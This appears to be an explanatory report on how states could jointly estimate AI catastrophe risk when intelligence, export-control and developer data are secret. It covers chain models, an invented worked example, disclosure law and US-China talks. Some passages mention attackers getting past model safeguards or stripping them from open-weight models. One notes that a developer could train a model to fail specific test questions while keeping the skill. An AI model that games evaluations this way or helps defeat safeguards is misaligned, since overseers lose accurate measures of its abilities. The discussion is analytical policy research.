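# Estimating AI catastrophe risk across states when key inputs are classified or proprietary

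## What a joint estimate needs and who holds each input

An AI catastrophe is an event in which the development or use of AI systems causes very large-scale harm. For example, an attacker might release a pathogen that a model helped to design, or an AI-enabled cyberattack might shut down a country's power supply for weeks. Researchers have begun to quantify such risks, much as nuclear engineers did for reactor accidents. In a *joint estimate*, two or more states together produce and accept a probability or expected frequency for an AI catastrophe.

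A joint estimate needs *hidden inputs*, which are facts or numbers that affect the estimate but that their holders will not show the other parties. Some are *classified information*, which a government has legally restricted to cleared people because disclosure would harm national security. Others are *export-control data*, meaning licence applications, shipment records and enforcement findings about controlled goods, here mainly the specialised chips on which AI models run. The rest are *proprietary information*, which companies keep secret for commercial, legal or security reasons. This includes model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training methods and unpublished test results.

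### What a risk estimate is, and why states might want a common one

Safety engineers treat risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition from an international safety standard and from a 1981 paper by Kaplan and Garrick, who described a risk as a scenario together with its likelihood and consequences. An estimate therefore has to specify the scenario, the period and the size of harm as well as the probability. For example, "a 1% risk from AI" means very little without a description such as "of an attack that kills more than a stated number of people within a year".

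Aviation shows what a mature estimate looks like. The US aviation regulator requires that failures which would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a model of a concrete threshold. Aircraft fly enough hours for engineers to test parts of that figure against experience, but nobody has comparable experience with AI catastrophes. Touzet and colleagues attribute most of the uncertainty to incomplete knowledge, because there is little history to learn from, the systems are hard to interpret, and outside researchers lack access that developers have. Of these causes, only unequal access is specific to joint estimates, because somebody already has the missing information.

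The harm from an AI catastrophe would often cross borders, so each state is exposed to its neighbours' carelessness and has reason to want a common risk estimate. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, adds a regulatory reason. If national AI institutes agree on the evidence, companies face fewer conflicting demands, and developers gain less by moving to the country with the weakest standards. Thurnherr treats how much risk is too much as a political choice for each government, and the likelihood of an event as something institutes can discuss on the evidence.

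Giving a number also reveals disagreement that words can hide. Two delegations could both sign a statement that the risk is "significant" even if their probability estimates differ by a factor of a thousand. Murray and colleagues similarly argue that a prediction phrased with a word like "significantly" is hard to falsify, whereas a predicted tenfold rise in damage can be checked against the damage figures when they come in.

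The result of a joint calculation may itself be sensitive, whether or not its inputs are. Thurnherr places risk estimates in a "gray area" of information that institutes should share only after weighing each case, because an attacker could learn from an estimate for a specific kind of misuse that breaking into a model is worth the effort.

No government appears to have published a joint estimate as of mid-November 2026, though allies could have produced one in secret. The United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models, have focused on talks and warnings. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, call the results of the official talks, which began in Geneva in 2024, modest. The main result was a November 2024 agreement not to give AI control of nuclear weapons. The two presidents'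 summit in September 2026 ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), although US officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the new dialogue would include prompt warnings of serious incidents and that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models before release. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that quotes him directly, does not mention a shared probability.

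Even for the incident line between the US and China, Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, expects that each government would first have to make its own companies report incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. A joint estimate needs much more than that, because it requires facts about events that have not happened.

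### Chain models of AI risk

Most of the recent quantitative work uses *chain models*. The modeller splits a path to harm into steps that must all occur, assigns each step a number and multiplies the numbers together. SaferAI, an AI risk management research organisation, published some of the most detailed examples in December 2025. Its general method multiplies the frequency of the events that start a chain, the probability that the whole chain completes, and the harm that follows. For deliberate misuse, Murray and colleagues split the frequency into the number of actors and the number of attempts each makes per year, because an AI model could attract new attackers and let existing ones work faster.

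Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. They broke each attack into steps with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 attacker tactics such as gaining initial access or moving from one machine to the next. The probability of success is then a product of conditional probabilities:

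P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(last step, given the one before)

In the report's model of ransomware attacks on smaller companies, the baseline chances of success without AI are 70% for gaining higher privileges, 65% for moving through the network and 80% for deploying the encryption. Although each value looks high, an attacker has only a 36% chance of completing all three steps. The attack also has other steps, and the report puts the overall chance of technical success at about 10%.

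The sources of the other numbers matter more for a joint estimate, and the same ransomware model shows them in unusual detail. Murray and colleagues wanted to estimate the number of criminal groups of about ten people who attack companies of a certain size in a certain way. No register of such groups exists, so they assumed 150 affiliates for each of the three largest ransomware services and 50 for each of five others, which makes 700. They counted roughly a third of these as groups of the right size and rounded to 200. They then applied percentages, some from security firms' surveys and some assumed: 40% target companies of this size, 40% of those both encrypt and steal data, and 29% of those break in through a software flaw. That leaves about 10 groups, with a low value of 1 and a high value of 40.

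They estimated attempts per group per year separately from staff time (150), known successes (350) and the income a group would need to keep going (400). They settled on 200, with a range from 75 to 500. Multiplying the low values for the number of groups and attempts per group gives 75 attempts a year, and multiplying the high values gives 20,000. Public data leaves a range this wide even though ransomware is a common crime with thousands of recorded victims. An intelligence service that had read the groups' messages might be able to count the attempts instead.

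Murray and colleagues fit a distribution to each factor, because multiplying best guesses would be statistically unsound. They then use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value from each distribution, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to obtain a spread of possible results.

To include AI in its estimate, SaferAI had to link what a model can do to what an attacker achieves with it. *Uplift* is the increase in an attacker's chance of success that comes from using an AI model. SaferAI calls this "efficacy uplift" and counts any growth in the number of attacks separately. As evidence, it used scores on Cybench and BountyBench, two public sets of 40 hacking problems each. Nine security experts then estimated how likely an attacker would be to complete a given step with a model's help, if a particular task were the hardest that the model could solve. The experts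 gave a best guess, a low and a high value, and their confidence in that range, then met to discuss their reasons and estimated again. For the other eight kinds of attack, the answers came from simulated experts, which were a language model playing five professional roles.

The earlier study *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses structured expert judgement for power plants. There is even less history to draw on for AI. In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage rose when attackers had the best AI of autumn 2025. These results deserve only modest trust, because Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions and stronger models have appeared since.

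In their comparison of estimators, human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of actors, than about probabilities, perhaps because a probability cannot exceed 1. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their quantity estimates were as much as 70% lower, and the two groups' estimates of the total rise in risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. All of these estimators worked from the same public material, so sharing every secret file would not make two national teams agree on one number. Secrecy does block the usual way to reduce disagreement, though. In the SaferAI procedure, experts narrow their differences by explaining their reasons to one another, and an official whose reason is a classified report cannot do that.

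A small experiment in the methodology paper also supports this. Murray and colleagues altered three of the twelve probabilities in a model before sending it to an expert reviewer, and he objected to all three. The result is encouraging for public inputs, though it comes from a single reviewer. He could catch the changes because he had independent knowledge of the field, which a foreign reviewer of a hidden input would lack.

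Other researchers divide the chain into different steps. Wisakanto and colleagues, whose formula Murray and colleagues discuss, multiply the probabilities that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows the misuse. Luca Righetti has estimated how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would become if AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science undergraduates able to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) sets thresholds for cyber risk using Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each probability depends on the ones that feed into it. SaferAI also represents its chains as Bayesian networks.

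The SaferAI cyber models need some changes before they can be used to estimate catastrophe. They measure average yearly damage in dollars, and their developers concede that this handles rare, enormous losses poorly and that decision-makers may prefer the probability of exceeding a given level of harm. The developers also assume that attackers have full use of the AI model. Murray and colleagues left out the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards because determined attackers could already get past most of them, but they suggest adding it as a factor. No factor covers whether an attacker could obtain or run a capable model, which depends partly on who has the chips.

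### An invented example

The following example makes those changes. All its figures are invented. It counts AI-assisted attacks above an agreed level of harm and leaves out accidents, loss of control and attacks without AI.

**Expected catastrophic attacks a year = N × a × c × s × b**

- **N** is the number of groups in the world that are both capable of such an attack and willing to try. Intelligence puts it between 2 and 20.
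- **a** is the number of attempts per group per year. The parties agree on 0.1, or one attempt per group per decade.
- **c** is the chance that a capable enough model is within a group's reach, between 0.25 and 1. It turns on chip holdings and so on export-control data.
- **s** is the chance that an attempt succeeds with the model's help. Developers' tests put it between 0.5% and 5%.
- **b** is the chance that the model's safeguards fail to stop the group from using it, between 10% and 50%. The evidence again lies with developers.

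Setting every input to its lowest value gives 2 × 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.000025 expected attacks a year, or one every 40,000 years. Setting every input to its highest gives 20 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.05, or one every 20 years. The high result is 2,000 times the low one, although no single input varies by more than a factor of ten. A government might reasonably turn to other dangers if it believed the low figure, but hardly if it believed the high one.

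An expected number is not yet a probability. If attacks happen independently and at a steady rate, the probability of at least one in a year is

P = 1 − exp(−expected number)

where exp(−x) is the chance that no attack occurs when x are expected. At the top of the range this gives 1 − exp(−0.05), or about 4.9% a year. At the bottom it gives 0.0025%. For numbers this small the probability and the expected number almost coincide, so either will do for comparing estimates.

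Independence is a simplification. One trick for defeating a model's safeguards may work for every group at once, so attacks would come in clusters. Suppose that at the top of the range the safeguards either fail for everybody all year or hold for everybody, with even odds. The expected number is still 0.05, but the chance of at least one attack drops slightly, to about 4.8%. A link between c and b matters more. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model, whose developer has published the weights, and try to remove its safeguards. Where the models within reach are open-weight, c and b are both high, so multiplying their separate averages gives too low an answer.

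Two honest teams can also use the same formula and reach different estimates. Suppose both accept c = 1, s = 5% and b = 50%, but State A's intelligence service has found 20 groups and State B's has found 2. State A estimates 0.05 attacks a year and State B estimates 0.005. This tenfold gap comes entirely from a list of names that State A will not share, so discussing method cannot close it.

Matching totals can be just as misleading. Suppose State A knows of the 20 groups but has no access to developers' tests, so it guesses that s is 0.5%. State B has test results that show 5% but knows of only 2 groups. With c = 1 and b = 50%, State A calculates 20 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.005 × 0.5 = 0.005, and State B calculates 2 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.005. The delegations sign because their results agree, but each state got one input wrong. Combining State A's count of groups with State B's test results gives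 0.05, ten times the figure they signed. A joint estimate therefore has to combine the states' inputs one by one, rather than compare or average their final answers.

### Who holds each input

Intelligence services hold the count of groups, N, and usually several services each see part of it. Two services cannot add their totals, since some groups will appear on both lists. The true joint count lies anywhere between the longer list and the sum of the two, and settling it requires matching identities, which are more sensitive than the totals. Attempts per group, a, is the only input the parties can set openly, using the record of past attacks. That record also provides a rough check on N. If 20 groups each made 0.1 attempts a year, there would be two attempts a year worldwide, and long quiet periods would be evidence against that estimate unless most attempts fail unseen.

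The offices that license chip exports and investigate smuggling have the best records for c. They know what a company applied to ship and what inspectors later found. But they can miss a group that has no chips of its own and instead rents computing power or steals access to someone else's model, so estimating c also requires intelligence reports.

The evidence for s and b originates in companies, and their own governments may not have it. Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin argue in a Project Syndicate commentary, *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, that the leading developers in the United States and China do not give their governments the information that even an incident line would need. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre (CAISSI in press reports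 of autumn 2026), has about $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which also tests advanced models. China has broad authority over its technology companies, but Lee and Hedlin find that oversight is spread over several ministries and agencies and that there is no specialised central body like CAISI. A state that wants to contribute s or b to a joint estimate may therefore have to obtain the number domestically first.

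Even when an institute has test results, timing affects whether it can share them. Thurnherr classes results for an unreleased model as "high trust" information, which institutes should not share with an international network by default but might share with particular allies. After the model's release, the same results move into the gray area. This is awkward for a joint estimate because the newest models are the most likely to change s.

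Each input has some public substitute, usually a rougher one. Murray and colleagues had to rely almost entirely on such substitutes. They report that much of the data they wanted is not public, because attackers publish little and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. The table lists the five inputs of the invented example and their public substitutes.

| Input | Range in the example | Who holds the best evidence | Kind of secrecy | Nearest public substitute |
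|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, capable and willing groups | 2 to 20 | Intelligence services | Classified information | Counts built up from police reports, court cases and security firms' data |
| a, attempts per group per year | 0.1 | No single holder; the parties agree on it | None | The record of past attacks |
| c, chance that a capable enough model is within reach | 0.25 to 1 | Export-licensing and enforcement offices, with some help from intelligence | Export-control data, partly classified | Published chip sales, known data centres, open-weight models available for download |
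| s, success per attempt with the model's help | 0.5% to 5% | Developers; AISI and CAISI for models they have tested | Proprietary information | Public benchmark scores, which experts convert into probabilities; published uplift studies |
| b, chance that safeguards fail | 10% to 50% | Developers; AISI and CAISI for models they have tested | Proprietary information | Published reports of users and testers getting past safeguards |

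## Why governments withhold intelligence and export-control data

Governments hold much of the evidence on N, the number of capable and willing groups in the invented example, and on c, the chance that a group can obtain a capable enough model. A delegation could get both figures from colleagues at home but not be allowed to share them. Officials have several reasons for refusing, and an arrangement that addresses one may not address another.

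### What a disclosure gives away

Intelligence services are most protective of their *sources and methods*, the people, devices and techniques they use to obtain intelligence. Suppose one of the 20 groups that State A knows about has six members, who have discussed their plans only face to face. If State A describes the group to other governments and the description leaks, the members will conclude that one of them is an informant or that their room was bugged. Even a leaked count of known groups can alert them if it rises from 19 to 20 in the week after they meet.

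How much an intelligence service fears a leak depends on who receives the information. Byman (2025), in *Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Allies and Partners*, drew on more than 35 interviews with officials and experts in the United States and allied countries. He notes that jihadist groups, the main subject of sharing after September 2001, had little chance of planting spies in a Western service, whereas China and Russia are much more capable and are trying hard to do so. Sharing with more partners also increases the risk. Byman cites the scholar Jennifer Sims, who argues that the least trusted member generally determines the quality of what a group exchanges. Members often share only reports too general to be very useful. In a joint estimate between rivals, the least trusted member is the rival itself, which would receive the secret directly.

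A government that shares a figure can also reveal to a rival what it does not know. State B in the example knows of only 2 groups. If it admits this, State A learns that State B is unaware of at least 18 of the groups on State A's list. A hostile State A could keep quiet about them, or protect one that it secretly supports. Estimates of computing power create the same problem. If a government tells its rival how many AI chips it thinks the rival has, the rival can subtract that number from its actual total to work out how many it has managed to hide.

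Some figures are hard to produce without a capability that the state would rather keep secret. For cyberattacks, a very precise value for s, the chance that an attempt succeeds, suggests that the state has carried out such attacks or rehearsed them on a realistic copy of a power grid. Similarly, if a test of an AI model's hacking ability includes a software flaw that only the government has found, anyone who reads the test learns about the flaw and learns that the government was keeping it for its own use. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, mostly criticises secrecy in AI testing but acknowledges that a classified test stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and cannot detect.

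A state often cannot decide for itself whether to share intelligence, because under *originator control* whoever supplied the intelligence decides whether the recipient may pass it on. Suppose State A knows of 20 groups but learned of 10 of them from an ally that refuses to let anyone else know. State A can then report only the other 10. With c = 1, s = 5% and b = 50%, the expected number of attacks falls from 0.05 to 0.025 a year, although nobody in State A believes the lower figure. Such refusals bias a count of threats downwards, because they only ever remove groups. Anyone judging a joint estimate should therefore ask whether a state's count covers everything it knows or only what it may share.

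Governments also worry that publishing a threshold helps attackers stay under it. A smuggler who knows that inspectors examine orders above a certain size can split one order into several. The argument for secrecy is strong when the threshold is only loosely connected to the danger, since the smuggler can stay under the limit and still get all the chips. It is weaker when the threshold measures the danger itself, as a speed limit does, because a driver who stays just below the limit is doing what the government wants. A test of a model's hacking ability falls in between. A developer could train a model to fail the specific questions without removing the underlying skill, which is a good reason to hide the questions but less clearly a reason to hide what level of skill counts as dangerous.

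Agencies withhold some information for none of these reasons. Byman found that US agencies often mark reports NOFORN ("not releasable to foreign nationals") even when the reports contain nothing especially sensitive about sources and methods. Individual officers risk harsh penalties if they release something by mistake. Corbett and Danoy, former senior British and US intelligence officers, reached similar conclusions in *Beyond NOFORN* (2022). They cite the rapid growth in sharing after the 2001 attacks and again over Ukraine as evidence that governments impose many of the restrictions on themselves and can change them. If an agency has withheld an input to a joint estimate out of habit, it may therefore release it once a senior official asks.

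### The rules on disclosure to foreign governments

US intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 403 when deciding what foreigners may see. Corbett and Danoy show that the directive encourages agencies to write reports at a level that foreign partners can receive, but restricts sharing to cases that fit US policy and from which the United States can expect an identifiable benefit. The head of each agency and its disclosure officers make the decision, so a cautious agency can read the directive as support for refusing by default. One former official told Corbett and Danoy that the United States has no information-sharing policy, only security policies with exceptions.

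An official who wants to use another agency's intelligence must ask the agency that produced it. The directive generally gives that agency seven working days to answer a routine request. If four agencies contributed to a count of groups, each can refuse to share its own part. An agency can also offer a *sanitised summary*, which rewrites the finding to avoid revealing how the agency obtained the information. American reports often put this summary below a "tearline", a mark that separates the releasable text from the rest. For N, such a summary might give a range without naming any group.

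Governments that trust one another can share much more under these rules. The Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) have shared intercepted communications and finished assessments for more than 70 years. Byman quotes a senior British official as saying that readers in London and Washington seldom know which country produced a given intercept. A former intelligence official also told him that agencies benefit from exchanging raw intelligence because each can then check the other's work. Governments making a joint estimate of N need to be able to check each other's work in the same way.

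Byman also cites former US defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld's observation that people working from the same facts tend to reach roughly the same conclusions. That seems too optimistic for this subject, given how widely SaferAI's experts disagreed about quantities. Sharing intelligence would narrow the gap between estimates only for quantities that someone has counted.

Rival states share intelligence less often, but the rules do not forbid it. US agencies have a duty to warn the intended victims of some attacks, and in March 2024 the United States warned Russia of a terrorist threat before gunmen attacked a concert hall near Moscow. Such a warning concerns one plot and reveals little about how many others the agency is watching.

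The separate US National Disclosure Policy covers classified military information. It normally bans disclosure to foreign governments, but the interagency committee that administers it can grant exceptions. The committee generally requires that the disclosure benefit the United States and that the recipient protect the information about as well as the United States would. The two governments also need an agreement on how to handle what they share.

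*Sharing Classified Info with Foreign Governments* (Aftergood, 2017) reports that between 2007 and 2011 the US Missile Defense Agency asked a committee three times for permission to disclose classified information about its flight tests to Russian officials. The committee agreed each time, but only to let the Russians hear and see the information under controlled conditions. Russia sent people to the tests in 2007 and 2010, but the agency issued no invitations to the third test, in August 2011. The agency's director told Congress in 2016 that it had never sought such permission for China.

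The precedent is encouraging because it involved a rival and one of the most sensitive subjects in the relationship. On the same terms, a delegation could view a count of groups or a test score on a screen but not keep a copy. The Russian visitors could at least watch a real missile fly, but this delegation could not check the figure it was shown.

In the United States, nuclear weapons data falls under a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Information about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons is *Restricted Data* from the moment it exists, so no official has to classify it first. The answer key to a test of whether AI models can help design a warhead would almost certainly qualify, and a model's correct answers might as well. An ordinary disclosure exception is not enough to release such material. The Act allows transfers to allies, mainly for defence planning, under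 formal agreements that go before Congress, and the United States has shared weapon design information with Britain under a 1958 agreement. A joint estimate with most other states would probably have to leave out nuclear uplift or accept a statement, without supporting evidence, of whether a model provides it.

China's state secrets law covers more subjects, protecting information about economic and social development and about science and technology, as well as defence and diplomacy. A 2024 revision added "work secrets", meaning information that is not a state secret but whose release would have some adverse effect. A government laboratory's figures on its computing power, or its record of failed safety tests, could easily fall into one of these categories. The law does allow agencies to give state secrets to foreign bodies under separate state rules, and it requires officials to publish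 whatever other laws oblige them to.

Data that is not secret may still need clearance before it leaves China. Under the data security law of 2021 and the rules that followed it, an organisation that wants to send "important data" abroad must pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Since March 2024 organisations have had to apply for that assessment only if a regulator has told them, or announced publicly, that their data is important. Data from trade and academic cooperation is exempt if it includes no personal or important data, so a Chinese university could probably send ordinary benchmark scores to a foreign colleague. The 2021 law also bars anyone from giving data stored in China to a foreign court or law-enforcement body without official approval. That rule would presumably apply if a US export-enforcement officer asked a Chinese data centre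 where its chips came from.

### Export-control data

Unlike most intelligence, which is secret from the start, most export-control data begins as business paperwork. An application for a US licence to export chips names the seller, buyer, intermediaries and end user, and gives the chips' type, number, value and intended use. Exporters also file electronic shipment records with the government, showing what left the country, when and for whom. Smuggling investigators collect evidence missing from these documents, such as a front company's bank transfers or the serial numbers of chips that inspectors could not find at the declared address. They may also have informants or intercepted messages.

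These records bear on a joint estimate because computing power limits who can train and run advanced models. An analyst might break down a rival's supply like this:

**Usable computing power = licensed chips that arrived + smuggled chips + chips made at home + capacity rented abroad**

The analyst would weight each chip by its speed and leave out any that were broken or idle. Shipment records give the best figure for licensed chips. Investigators know something about smuggled chips, but they know least about successful smuggling. The rival knows how many working chips its factories produce. A user in one country can also rent a chip in another and run a model on it without the chip crossing a border, so rented capacity appears in cloud companies' customer records.

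Outside researchers estimate some of these quantities from published sales, but they cannot see the files, and each type of record can mislead on its own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, states that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that the H200 remained the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese buyers had placed few orders. Treating permission to buy as a purchase would therefore overstate the number of chips in China. Bessent added that China's own chipmakers were probably many years behind. That gap is important to any estimate of Chinese computing power, but he was defending US policy, and the report mentions no supporting evidence. Chinese officials know how many chips their factories produce but have no obvious reason to correct him.

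A rival's total affects the value a state chooses for c. A state that has found a large smuggled stock will assume that more organisations can run capable models, including some that guard them badly, and will choose a higher value than a state that has seen only the licences. Choosing 1 instead of 0.25 changes the estimate by a factor of four.

A single investigation can involve both company secrets and classified intelligence. US authorities are investigating an AI-chip executive for possible smuggling, according to *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report in Mint. The report describes her as a suspected Chinese agent with ties to a company called Megaspeed International, and Bessent has criticised the Commerce Department for leaving that company off a trade blacklist. A file on such a case would probably hold customers' names and prices, which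 are company secrets, alongside classified counterintelligence reports. The government cannot publish the sales records without harming the companies that supplied them. Those companies have not seen the counterintelligence reports, so they cannot explain the government's suspicions.

The confidentiality clause of the US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the Commerce Department to withhold licence applications, its decisions on them, evidence from investigations and anything it receives under an international agreement, and it exempts all of these from freedom of information requests. The Secretary of Commerce may still release information after finding that release is in the national interest, congressional committees can ask for it, and enforcement agencies can share it with one another. The clause is mainly about release to the public and does not by itself settle what officials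 may tell a foreign government in confidence, where the classification rules also apply.

Governments can release totals more easily than individual files. The Commerce Department has in the past published licensing figures by country that do not identify the applicants. For c, a total might be most of what another state needs, since the risk depends much more on how many capable chips are hidden than on who sold them. But if a government published a total for smuggled chips, the smugglers would still learn how much its investigators had missed.

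Such figures also go out of date quickly. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. If the rule works, rented capacity will shrink, and any estimate from October will be too high. In the same week Trump suggested the United States might allow sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, which would push the figure up again.

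### The US turn to secrecy in 2026

Until June 2026 other governments could learn something about AI models from the assessments published by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. That changed after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. It also required them to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models qualify.

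Participation is voluntary for developers, and the order cannot be read as creating compulsory licensing. Developers may ask the government whether a model qualifies, and may give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners. Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not mention foreign governments. If the NSA produces an assessment, it would presumably be the originating agency under the ordinary disclosure rules, and an ally that wanted the result would have to persuade the NSA to share it. The process covers only hacking, so even public results would not help estimate the risk of biological attacks.

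About a week later, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Hindustan Times reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, cites unnamed people familiar with the matter for this and names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials behind the instruction. CAISI kept testing models internally. Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence, and companies including OpenAI urged the administration to preserve CAISI's role. The report suggests that a dispute over who controls testing contributed to the halt, along with any judgement about what adversaries could learn.

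*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a White House official who said the government had finished its testing framework by the August deadline. The White House told Semafor that it had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to publish the details. The public knows that the tests exist and that developers may decline them, but not what counts as a dangerous result. In the same month, members of Congress began asking why CAISI's reports had stopped.

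By November CAISI had lost some of its independence too. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, cites two former officials who said the administration had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. CAISI was still not publishing and had no permanent leader. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, while Lee and Hedlin put it at about $15 million. Some critics fear the White House could alter or soften findings to suit the industry. Others think closer contact with the president might bring the centre more money and attention.

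The security case for keeping the tests themselves secret is fairly strong. A published set of hacking problems would show foreign services which methods the NSA understands, and developers could train models on the answers. Semafor's columnist adds that early access gives the government a head start on new means of attack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. He also doubts that the framework hides much, because nobody yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe.

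Critics focus on the judgements the government makes with the tests. Hickok objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. She contrasts this with drug approval and vehicle safety, where the government publishes criteria and outsiders can eventually examine the records. She also expects very few foreign governments to trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use. This is probably her most damaging objection for a joint estimate. An ally told only that a model is "covered" learns that it scored above a threshold, but not what the threshold is. An ally told that a model is not "covered" learns even less, because the developer may never have submitted it.

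Another objection is that nobody outside the agencies can catch a mistake. In FAS's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the process independently. They already have secure facilities and take no money from the models' developers. This would add a check without publishing any test questions. But the centres are less independent of the government, since they work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. A foreign government might value their opinion more than the NSA's alone, but it would still be relying on American institutions to check one another.

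The arguments for secrecy apply mainly to test questions and specific weaknesses, while critics mainly want to know the criteria, the procedure and the overall results, so the two sides disagree less than it first seems. A government could publish that a model raises an amateur's chance of completing some kind of attack from one stated range to another, and keep every test question secret. Thurnherr warns that risk estimates in general could help an attacker choose a model, and this one could too. But it would reveal far less than the tests, and someone estimating risk across states needs little more.

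### What the United States and China agreed to exchange

The United States and its main rival, China, have meanwhile agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for incidents. Each government published a short statement after the September 2026 summit, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The statements are almost the same, except that the White House uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, where the Chinese State Council uses "AI". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

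According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in his 10 November speech that the dialogue's purpose was to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding between the two systems.

None of this would give either side a value for a hidden input. Incident reports would improve the record of past attacks, and therefore the agreed value of a and the rough check on N. But they would arrive only after something had gone wrong, and the other side could learn from each report what the reporting government can detect, so both governments have a reason to report less than they see. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects could help the two sides define s and b the same way, which would make their estimates easier to combine. But American officials would have to decide what they could say about testing while their own hacking tests remain classified.

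The agreements do not cover the data behind c either. The United States tightened its chip controls three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump did not mention chips in his opening remarks, and CNA found no reference to them in China's account of the meeting. In the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the new rules. Neither side is likely to volunteer records of chip holdings while the other uses such information to write or evade export controls.

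Bessent said that the presidents had agreed at the Shenzhen meeting that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement released after the talks included this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Xi also called for closer communication on AI safety risks. A modeller could take the understanding as weak evidence that both leaders worry about automated escalation, but it provides no figure for an estimate.

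The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (UDN). Bessent and China's Vice Premier He Lifeng led the September round. Caixin's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), dated 24 November, still described the next round as due that month. It is unconfirmed whether the meeting took place, and neither government appears to have published any result. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

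## Why developers' model details do not reach other states

Most of the evidence on s and b, the inputs of the invented example that depend on AI models, starts out in developers' own files. At that point, no intelligence officer has to clear it for release, and developers could publish most of it immediately. They seldom do, partly for commercial and legal reasons and partly because some of the details would help attackers. When they share the evidence with their own government, it can become even harder for another state to obtain.

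### What developers fear from disclosure

An estimator would want at least seven details about each leading model.

| Detail | What it would help to estimate | What the developer fears |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished test scores | s | Competitors, who learn that a training method works; regulators, who may treat a high score as a reason to step in |
| Results with safeguards removed | s, separately from b | Theft and misuse, because the results show what a stolen copy could do |
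| Safeguard failure rates | b | Misuse by people who learn which tricks work; litigation after an attack |
| Incident logs | b, and the record of past attempts behind a | Litigation; regulators |
| Training compute (the number of calculations it took to train the model) | How soon others could build a similar model, and so c | Competitors, who could work out costs and methods; regulators whose rules depend on compute |
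| Security against theft | c | Theft, because a description of the defences shows where they are weak |
| Internal models not yet released | Next year's s | Competitors; theft; regulators who might delay the release |

Thurnherr points out that a leaked test result can lead rivals to research they would not otherwise have thought promising. If a developer's hacking scores suddenly doubled, its rivals would know that a recent change in training had worked and would start looking for it. If they also had figures for training compute, they would know how much of the gain came from extra chips and how much from better methods.

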